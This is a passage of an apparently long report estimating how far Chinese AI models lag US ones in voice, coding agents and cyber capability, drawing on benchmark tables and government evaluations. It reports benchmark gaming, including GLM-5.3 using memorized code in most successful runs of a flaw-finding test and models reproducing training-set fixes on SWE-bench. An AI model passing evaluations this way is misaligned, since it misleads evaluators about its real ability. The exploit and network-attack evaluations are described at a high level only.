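*A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) gives times for a talking character built this way. The software waited one second to be sure the user had finished, GPT-4o took 1.16 seconds to process the text, and speech synthesis took 0.4 seconds. These steps took about 2.6 seconds, and processing for the character's personality, emotions and face brought the total to 4.7. The chain in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) was faster, averaging 1.5 seconds with a small language model on a local machine. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode was also a chain, and OpenAI put its average delay at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 with GPT-4.

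A chain also loses much of what a voice conveys. The language model receives only a transcript, which doesn't show whether the user was laughing, whispering or upset. Its reply is also plain text, so the model that reads it aloud has to infer the right tone.

### Speech as tokens

GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in one neural network. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average and in as little as 232.

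OpenAI didn't explain how GPT-4o represents sound, but published models of this kind turn speech into tokens. A tokenizer cuts the recording into short frames and replaces each frame with the closest entry in a fixed list of sounds. *GLM-4-Voice* (2024) describes a Zhipu voice model that uses 12.5 tokens per second, so each token stands for 80 milliseconds of sound. The language model predicts these tokens much as it predicts words, and a decoder turns them back into sound.

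This saves time because the system can start speaking before it has finished its reply. If the decoder needs ten tokens to begin and the model generates 50 per second, the first sound is ready after 0.2 seconds, plus the decoder's own processing time. Tone can also survive if the tokens capture it.

Kyutai, a non-profit lab in Paris, published the first detailed public account of a system that could listen and speak at once. It put its Moshi model online in July 2024, before most ChatGPT users had GPT-4o's voice mode, and released the paper and weights in September. Moshi processes the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams, so it doesn't have to wait for its turn. Kyutai measured a delay of about 200 milliseconds. Moshi's audio tokenizer runs at 12.5 frames per second, the rate that Zhipu used in October. Chinese labs therefore had a working design to study, though not OpenAI's.

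### The Chinese voice models

Zhipu released GLM-4-Voice with open weights in October 2024, after training it on a trillion tokens of speech and text. It speaks Chinese and English but waits for the user to finish speaking, so it lacked part of what made GPT-4o's demonstration impressive. ByteDance added real-time voice to its Doubao chatbot app in January 2025, and users could interrupt the chatbot. ByteDance said that Chinese-speaking testers preferred Doubao to GPT-4o in a comparison it ran itself.

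StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, published the weights of Step-Audio in February. Its language model processed speech directly, but in live conversation it still produced text that a separate model converted to speech, as in earlier voice systems.

Alibaba followed in March with a design that also has two parts but connects them more closely (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*). The Thinker writes the reply as text. The Talker produces speech tokens from both that text and the Thinker's internal representations, and can start before the text is complete. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), published in September, describes the successor and gives a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds before the first sound. The third generation came in April 2026 (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*).

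Alibaba's 234 milliseconds for Qwen3-Omni is a calculated minimum for the model alone, while OpenAI's 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o is an average response time, so the figures don't show that Qwen3-Omni was faster. Neither figure includes delay from the user's internet connection.

### Independent tests of voice

Independent tests have mostly left out the leading Chinese voice systems. *Talking Turns* (2025) recorded more than two and a half hours of conversation with GPT-4o and compared its turn-taking with that of Moshi and of a system that chains separate speech and language models. The Chinese models in the study, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, were tested only on recognising turn changes and interruptions in recordings.

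*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 221 items each, including pauses, interruptions and long conversations. The systems included Moshi, OpenAI's GPT-Live and GPT-Realtime, and Google's Gemini Live, but the only Chinese one was Freeze-Omni, a 2024 research model from Tencent and two universities. Some questions in the long conversations were about details the user had never given, such as which shop to go to. The American hosted systems answered 67–88% of these correctly, while Freeze-Omni and the other open systems answered 14–35%. The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about Doubao or Qwen3.5-Omni, which are much newer than Freeze-Omni.

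Replying quickly also isn't the same as conversing well. The chain got the highest score for spoken tasks, 38 out of 50, despite its poor timing, and only Gemini Live usually whispered when asked to. GPT-Live scored 86% for timing as the user heard it, but 56% after the researchers removed a network delay of about 1.5 seconds, which had presumably hidden replies that started too early. A fair comparison between Chinese and American systems would therefore have to control for the language of the test and the distance to each company's servers.

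### The three lags

All figures are in months. For GPT-4V, the longer demonstration and access lags are for Qwen-VL-Max, and the shorter ones are for Qwen-VL, a much weaker model. InternVL2.5 is the match for GPT-4o's image understanding, and Kimi K3 is the match for Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's vision tests. For GPT-4o's voice mode, the shorter access lag is for GLM-4-Voice and the longer one is for Doubao. Only the OCRBench v2 figures in the last column come from independent tests of both models.

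| US system | Demonstration lag | Access lag | Score lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5–10 | −1 to 4 | 4 on documents, 11 on MMMU (developers' scores) |
| GPT-4o, images | 7 | 7 | 7 on MMMU (developers' scores); on OCRBench v2, at most 11 in English and under 1 in Chinese |
| GPT-5, images | Under 1 | Under 1 | Developer's claim only |
| Claude Opus 4.8, images | At most 1.6 | At most 1.6 | Developer's tests only |
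| GPT-4o, voice | At most 5 | 1–4 | No independent test of the leading Chinese systems |

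## Coding agents and tool use after Claude

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's Claude models led in coding agents from October 2024. On public tests, Chinese labs took three to nine months to match the early Claude releases, and by late 2026 about a month to match some newer ones. The lags are longer on unpublished tests, and in several cases Chinese labs have not yet caught up.

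### The agent loop

A coding agent is a model that works in a loop with a harness, the program that connects the model to files and tools.

1. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as searching files, editing a file or running a command.
2. The model writes a tool call in a fixed format.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the result and chooses its next call, until it decides that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

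To fix a bug, for example, the model might run the tests, open the file named in the error message, change two lines and run the tests again. Computer use is the same loop, except that the calls are mouse clicks and keystrokes and the results are screenshots.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't repair its mistakes completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, but two models with similar success rates on short tasks can still have very different success rates on long ones.

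### What the training needs

Pretraining data contains a lot of finished code but few records of someone working through errors to produce it. Labs therefore have to build environments, which are sandboxed computers with a task, the necessary files and a way to check the outcome. For programming, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. The lab fine-tunes the model on long records of successful attempts, then uses reinforcement learning to reward new attempts that pass.

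Checking a model's software engineering work takes much longer than checking a mathematics answer, which was one reason DeepSeek's R1 gained little in software engineering. By mid-2025, Chinese labs had built systems to run many environments in parallel. Alibaba said it could run 20,000 at once for its Qwen3-Coder model.

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes how the company made practice tasks for general tool use, mostly by simulation.

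1. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had models invent more than 20,000 others. The real tools used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software that Anthropic had published in November 2024.
2. It generated thousands of agents with different instructions and tools, and gave each task a list of criteria for success.
3. One model played the user. Another imitated the tools, keeping track of what earlier calls had changed and varying the results.
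4. A judge model compared each record with the criteria, and the team kept only the successful ones for training.

Simulated tools require few resources but can behave unrealistically, so Moonshot used real code and real tests for programming tasks. Its system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

Z.ai's technical report on GLM-4.5 (2025) describes some agent training before reinforcement learning. After general pretraining, Z.ai trained the model on about 500 billion tokens of code grouped by project, which shows how files depend on one another. It then used about 100 billion tokens of long documents and synthetic agent records, in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. Those 100 billion tokens were less than half a percent of the 23 trillion used in total. During reinforcement learning, the model earned rewards for correct answers to web-research questions and for code that passed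 tests. A malformed tool call ended the attempt with no reward. When progress slowed, the team fine-tuned on the improved model's answers and resumed reinforcement learning with harder tasks.

### Computer use, and a Chinese product built on Claude

Anthropic opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024 with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. Within days, Zhipu showed AutoGLM, an agent that operated phone apps, but only testers could use it. ByteDance and Tsinghua University published UI-TARS, an open-weight model for operating computers and phones, in January 2025. They reported a score of 24.6% on OSWorld, higher than Claude's three months earlier. Two days later, OpenAI released Operator, which scored 38%. In April, an updated UI-TARS had a reported score of 42.5%.

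Manus, a general-purpose agent from the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, attracted worldwide attention in March 2025. It could research a question, write code and build a website from one request. A co-founder confirmed that it ran on Claude and on adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The start-up had built a good harness, but Manus does not show that a Chinese model could have done the work alone.

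### From Claude Code to Kimi K2

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in the command line, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and made it generally available in May. Alibaba followed in July with Qwen Code, which it adapted from Google's open-source equivalent. Moonshot and Z.ai also made their models work inside Claude Code, so programmers could keep using Anthropic's tool and replace only the model.

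The table shows the developers' own scores, in per cent, on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard coding test.

| Model | Date | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 22 October 2024 | 49.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22 July 2025 | 67.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 64.2 |
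| MiniMax-M2 | 27 October 2025 | 69.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 80.9 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 77.8 |

The first Chinese lab to pass Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so four and a half months after its release, and two more followed within 17 days. This timing suggests that the three labs had been solving the same problems in parallel since the spring.

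Developers' scores depend heavily on the harness. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 in January 2025, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it used a fixed pipeline that led the model through finding and fixing the bug, so R1 never had to choose its own tools. R1 scored 25.4% in CAISI's harness. CAISI's set-up evidently lowers scores for both countries' models, since it measured 56.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 15 points below Moonshot's figure, and 63.0% for GPT-5, 12 points below OpenAI's.

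The harness also affects how useful a model is. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, but it wasn't better to use, which they attribute to Anthropic's superior harness. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5 on the same tests, which cover command-line work, web research, banking customer service and programming.

### A public test and an unpublished one

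SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. The agent receives the project's code and a report, and has to change the code so that the relevant tests pass. The solutions have been on GitHub for years.

OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped using it in February 2026. Its researchers found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce parts of the original fixes. Of the 138 problems they examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the bug report.

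That makes at least 82 faulty problems in a set of 500, so a model that hasn't seen the answers is unlikely to score much above 84%. CAISI measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Mythos Preview. CAISI's version has 489 problems, so the limit isn't exact, but the scores suggest that American models also benefit from having seen the answers.

In PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark, the agent rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. This requires much more new code than SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI gives the agent twice the token budget. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

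| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (US) | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 75% | 42% |
| Opus 4.6 (US) | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 (US) | 87% | 61% |
| Mythos Preview (US) | 90% | 80% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public test and 16 on the unpublished one. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test and 36 on the unpublished one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The PortBench scores have standard errors of about three to five points, which is too imprecise to rank the two Chinese models against each other, but the gap to Opus 4.6 is too large to be noise.

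METR, an American research organisation, found a similar difference for an earlier model. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, and it keeps most of its tasks unpublished. In November 2025, it estimated a time horizon of about 54 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, roughly the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 had passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet four and a half months after Claude's release. METR's estimate had a wide margin of error, and METR ran Kimi K2 Thinking through an outside hosting company, which may have lowered the result. Earlier that year, METR had judged DeepSeek's mid-2025 models similar to American models from late 2024.

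### Front-end work and long tasks

Chinese models did best at building websites. Kimi K3 won Arena's front-end coding tests, according to Axios, 37 days after the release of Claude Fable 5. Arena's users write their own requests, so a lab can't train on the answers, though it can train for the visual style that voters like. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* concedes that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

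Moonshot also gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a chip's calculations. It reports that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. This work was useful to Moonshot, but its engineers know kernel optimisation very well and had every reason to train K3 for it.

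*GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, by the blogger thezvi, collected mixed user reactions from the days after the model's release. One user called it the first Chinese agent that could really keep working on a goal for hours. Another said it had set up custom error pages on a server cluster in two hours, for $7.32, after Opus 4.8 had failed. But GLM-5.2 had first read the record of that failed attempt, which gave it a useful clue.

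The complaints were about open-ended work. One user found GLM-5.2 excellent at puzzle-like programming but poor at real projects, where it ignored basic instructions. Another asked models to write a JavaScript engine and ran the results against more than 90,000 tests. GLM-5.2 ranked first among open models but only 12th overall. Its code was good, but it lost track of priorities over a very long session. These are individual reports, though the second task is similar to PortBench, which tests writing a large program from a known specification. thezvi estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on the tasks it could handle.

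### Training towards tests, or narrower ability

One explanation for the difference between public and unpublished results is that Chinese labs train towards the public tests. Cloutier and colleagues say that any developer can easily do this by building reinforcement learning environments that resemble a test's tasks. The model then learns real skills, but only for tasks close to those in the test.

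Kimi K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 60 to 44 after the firm replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and changed several other tests (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* and *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5*). Claude Opus 5's lead over K3 grew from three points to seven.

K3 solved 13% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Three months later, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 67%, the best result Artificial Analysis had measured (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Over the same period, the score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, rose from 59% to 61%. The much larger gain on Terminal-Bench suggests heavy training on terminal tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the progress to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of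 work.

The gain also appeared in real use. Agent Arena ranks models using signals from real users' sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Kimi K3's reliability at running commands was 4.5% below average, while K3.1 Pro's was 7.9% above, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3.1 Pro still ranked only 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

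CAISI's results also count against the idea that training towards tests is a distinctly Chinese habit. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on both SWE-bench Verified and the unpublished PortBench. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but only about one point higher on PortBench. GLM-5.2's odds of success were less than half of Opus 4.8's on both tests, so it shows no extra weakness on PortBench when compared with that model. It does when compared with GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 is unusually good at PortBench.

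The other explanation is that Chinese models are narrower, meaning that they are strong at some kinds of work and weak at others, whether or not the test is public. The best evidence comes from tests that Moonshot ran or chose to report itself:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (extended coding) | 51.7 | 42.5 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
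| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 79.6 | | 81.8 | 75.8 |
| Program Bench (coding) | 31.5 | 19.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 38.1 | 8.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

K3.1 Pro leads on extended coding but has less than half of Opus 5.5's score on Program Bench. Training towards available tests doesn't fully explain this, because K3.1 Pro should then do well on all of these tests. GLM-5.3's results are even more uneven. It equals Astra on SWE Marathon but scores 8.1 to Astra's 68.1 on scientific work in a terminal. The harnesses and settings behind these scores differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 25 to 60 points.

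Both explanations probably account for part of a change in the Artificial Analysis index in late October. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60% of the score comes from tests with private tasks or answers. It added FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's code. Within days, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from three points to 12. K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46, while Opus 5.5 led with 58.

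Privacy can't explain all of that gap. Terminal-Bench Science makes up 15% of the new index, and a revised set of difficult exam questions makes up 10%. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 25.2 points on the first and 21.5 on the second. These two shortfalls contribute 0.15 × 25.2 + 0.10 × 21.5 = 5.9 points, about half of the gap, and Moonshot could measure both itself.

PortBench's tasks are long as well as unpublished, and their length may also matter. CAISI's token budget could also disadvantage a model that needs many steps. It counts output tokens in full, each distinct input token at 23%, and all input, including repeats, at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones. If the harness resends the conversation at every step, bringing total input to 20 million tokens, the agent uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000 of its one-million-token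 budget. Users found GLM-5.2 wordier than its American rivals, so it may have run out of budget more often.

New, private tasks of the same kind and length as the public ones would test the two explanations more fairly. A large drop in scores would suggest training towards the test. CAISI has not published a PortBench score for Kimi K3, and the preliminary assessment by UK AISI and CAISI dealt with its hacking abilities. For now, the evidence for narrowness is stronger, partly because a lab that builds its environments around popular tests will also tend to produce a narrow model.

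### The three lags

All figures are in months. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the shorter score lag is for R1 in a fixed pipeline and the longer one is for Kimi K2 working as an agent. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet row, months are counted from the Claude Code preview. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on DeepSeek's own tests, but by GLM-5.2's release CAISI had found no Chinese model that equalled Opus 4.6 on either of its coding tests. In the last row, K3.1 Pro matches Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, only on terminal tasks.

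| US system | Demonstration lag | Access lag | Score lag, public tests | Score lag, held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, computer use | Under 1 to 3 | 3 | 3 (developers' scores) | No common test |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 3–9 | 3–9 | 3–9 (developers' scores) | No common test |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code | 4.5 | 4.5–5 | 4.5 (developers' scores) | At most 8.4 (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At most 4.8 | At most 4.8 | 4.8 | No common test |
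| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2–3 | 2–3 | Over 4 (SWE-bench Verified) | Over 4 (PortBench) |
| Claude Fable 5, front-end coding | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 (Arena votes) | No common test |
| Claude Opus 5.5, terminal tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Over 1 (Artificial Analysis index, mostly private) |

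## Cyber capability and models with restricted release

Hacking takes many of the same skills as long coding tasks, but the evidence on it depends less on developers' scores because the British and American governments run their own tests. The evidence has been more complicated since April 2026, because US labs have kept their strongest hacking models from the general public or released them with limits. By August, a Chinese model had come very close to the first of these, Claude Mythos Preview, at building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), but it had probably not matched Mythos Preview at hacking as a whole.

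### The restricted models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find flaws.

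The June ban on foreign users of Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, and the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says both companies make organisations register before using the models that are best at building exploits.

At least one publicly available model came close to Mythos Preview in cyber capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, solved 71.4% of UK AISI's hardest short tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports UK AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, scoring 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% in CAISI's measurements.

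### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI used two tests in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 flaws found since 2023 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score depends on how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code, the most serious outcome.

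The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | ExploitBench score | Full code execution | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 | |
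| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 | 6–7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks is unlikely to be bad luck. With a true success rate of 10%, it would fail all 41 only about once in 75 tries. The number of complete network attacks is less informative, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is a better guide.

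Both tests are easier than attacking a well-defended organisation. The simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was built with a route to the end. As in CAISI's earlier tests, the US models ran with some safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the work. The assessment was preliminary, and the testers ran only some of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

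### A lag of four to seven months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. In earlier tests that it didn't publish, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Both figures count back from an open-weight model's release to the release of a closed model with a similar score.

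On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. Each model had five attempts at 70 tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI gives this comparison less weight because it used few simulated networks, and because a model might stall from a lack of either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

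The headline range understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. The model matched Opus 4.5, then five months old, on short tasks, but it did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been at the frontier for hacking.

UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, which favors the expensive ones. One full-length network attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would therefore cover about 70 with DeepSeek's model.

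Other testers' results for GLM-5.2 agree with UK AISI's. CAISI puts the model four months behind US models on hacking, the same lag UK AISI found on short tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, places it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but finds it less reliable.

The narrowing looks less impressive when measured by the difficulty of the work. A follower can cut its lag in months without getting any closer in ability if the leader is improving faster than before. UK AISI, like METR, estimates time horizons, but for hacking tasks. Its estimate of their doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If the time horizon doubles every *T*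 months, a leader *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long. A lag of six to ten months at the old pace is a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, and a lag of four to seven months at the new pace is a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. This comparison is rough, because the second estimate may partly correct the first instead of showing a real acceleration.

Kimi K3's lag in months also looks ordinary. It did better than GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February, but worse on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, a model from April. That puts it about three to five months behind, no worse than its lag on Epoch's general index. The difference in scores was large because American models had improved a lot since April.

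UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its figures. It also says the figures can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Has a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview?

The first claims that Chinese systems matched Mythos came in June, about two months after Anthropic announced it. Mint, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Z.ai considered GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos at finding bugs, and that the Chinese security company 360 claimed the same for its tool Tulongfeng. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs with additional prompting, but so could Opus 4.8. None of these reports showed a Chinese system matching Mythos at building exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's ExploitBench run, against 57% for Mythos Preview.

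There is a much better case that GLM-5.3 matched US models' cyber capability. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54%. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

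In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench runs and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The difference between those rates, 12% and 14%, could be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI also found GLM-5.3's exploit-building similar to Mythos's.

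Anthropic was campaigning for regulation, so it had a reason to stress how dangerous a freely available Chinese model was. But it had a commercial reason not to admit that the model was nearly as good as its own, which makes the finding easier to believe.

Broader evidence suggests a longer lag. Barry puts the gap on Epoch's hacking index at six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3, released in August, at the US level of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The comparison covers only open-weight models, so a closed Chinese model could have done better. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

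Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none. But in another of Irregular's tests, models look for flaws planted in open-source code, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used code memorized during training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too. ExploitBench also relies on known flaws in open-source software, so memorization may raise the scores of both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

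GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench after 4.2 months, but the evidence doesn't show that it matched Mythos Preview in hacking overall. Attacking a whole network is a separate skill, which the later version of Mythos Preview demonstrated by completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score was also well below the 76% that the best US models had averaged in July.

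### How the forecasts are doing

In July, scaling01's projections for reaching Mythos Preview's level ranged from roughly seven to 14 months after its launch. The projection based on Z.ai's trend was 8.8 months, or the end of December 2026, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. GLM-5.3 got close at building exploits well before any of these dates, but this doesn't prove the projections wrong because they were for Epoch's general index, not hacking. By early November, seven months after the launch, the earliest of the projected dates had only just arrived.

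A statement by Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, is a better test. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that he said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. It also reported that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos. Adding that lag to Mythos Preview's launch gives a date between early September and early November. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview a few weeks before that period on ExploitBench, but the period ended without a match on Epoch's hacking index.

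### Why Kimi K3 did so badly

Kimi K3 was competitive with American models at ordinary programming, so its failure to achieve full code execution needs an explanation.

The public's lack of access to Mythos Preview can't be the main reason Kimi K3 lagged behind it, though it may have kept Moonshot from studying or copying the model. Kimi K3 was also well behind GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, and GLM-5.3 nearly caught up at building exploits while Mythos Preview was still restricted.

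The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that filters limited Kimi K3's hacking ability. If Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, it would have learned a lot about programming but little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks requests about them. This explanation fits Kimi K3 well but not Z.ai's models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than on hacking, whereas filtering should produce the opposite pattern. GLM-5.3 then more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, although US labs still had filters in place.

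A shortage of computing power is another plausible cause, though the problem isn't simply that the models are too small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, several times as many as GLM-5.3, but is much worse at building exploits. Z.ai also improved from 24% to 54% in two months without pretraining a new base model. The extra reinforcement learning may have taken a lot of computing power, and matching the best American models might take even more.

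The remaining explanation, that Moonshot did less training in this field, has the most support. Moonshot left hacking out of its published benchmarks, which suggests that hacking was not a priority. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for this work, but KrASIA reports that the ability emerged as Z.ai expanded reinforcement learning more generally. In both accounts, the improvement came from training after the base model was finished.

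### The three lags

All figures are in months, and running counts go up to early November 2026. GLM-5.2 is the match for Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.3 is the match for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview at building exploits. GPT-5.5's score comes from CAISI and GLM-5.3's from Z.ai, so the lag between those two models is approximate. The access lag for Mythos Preview is negative because anyone could download GLM-5.3 from late August, while Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public.

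| US system | Demonstration lag | Access lag | Score lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 |
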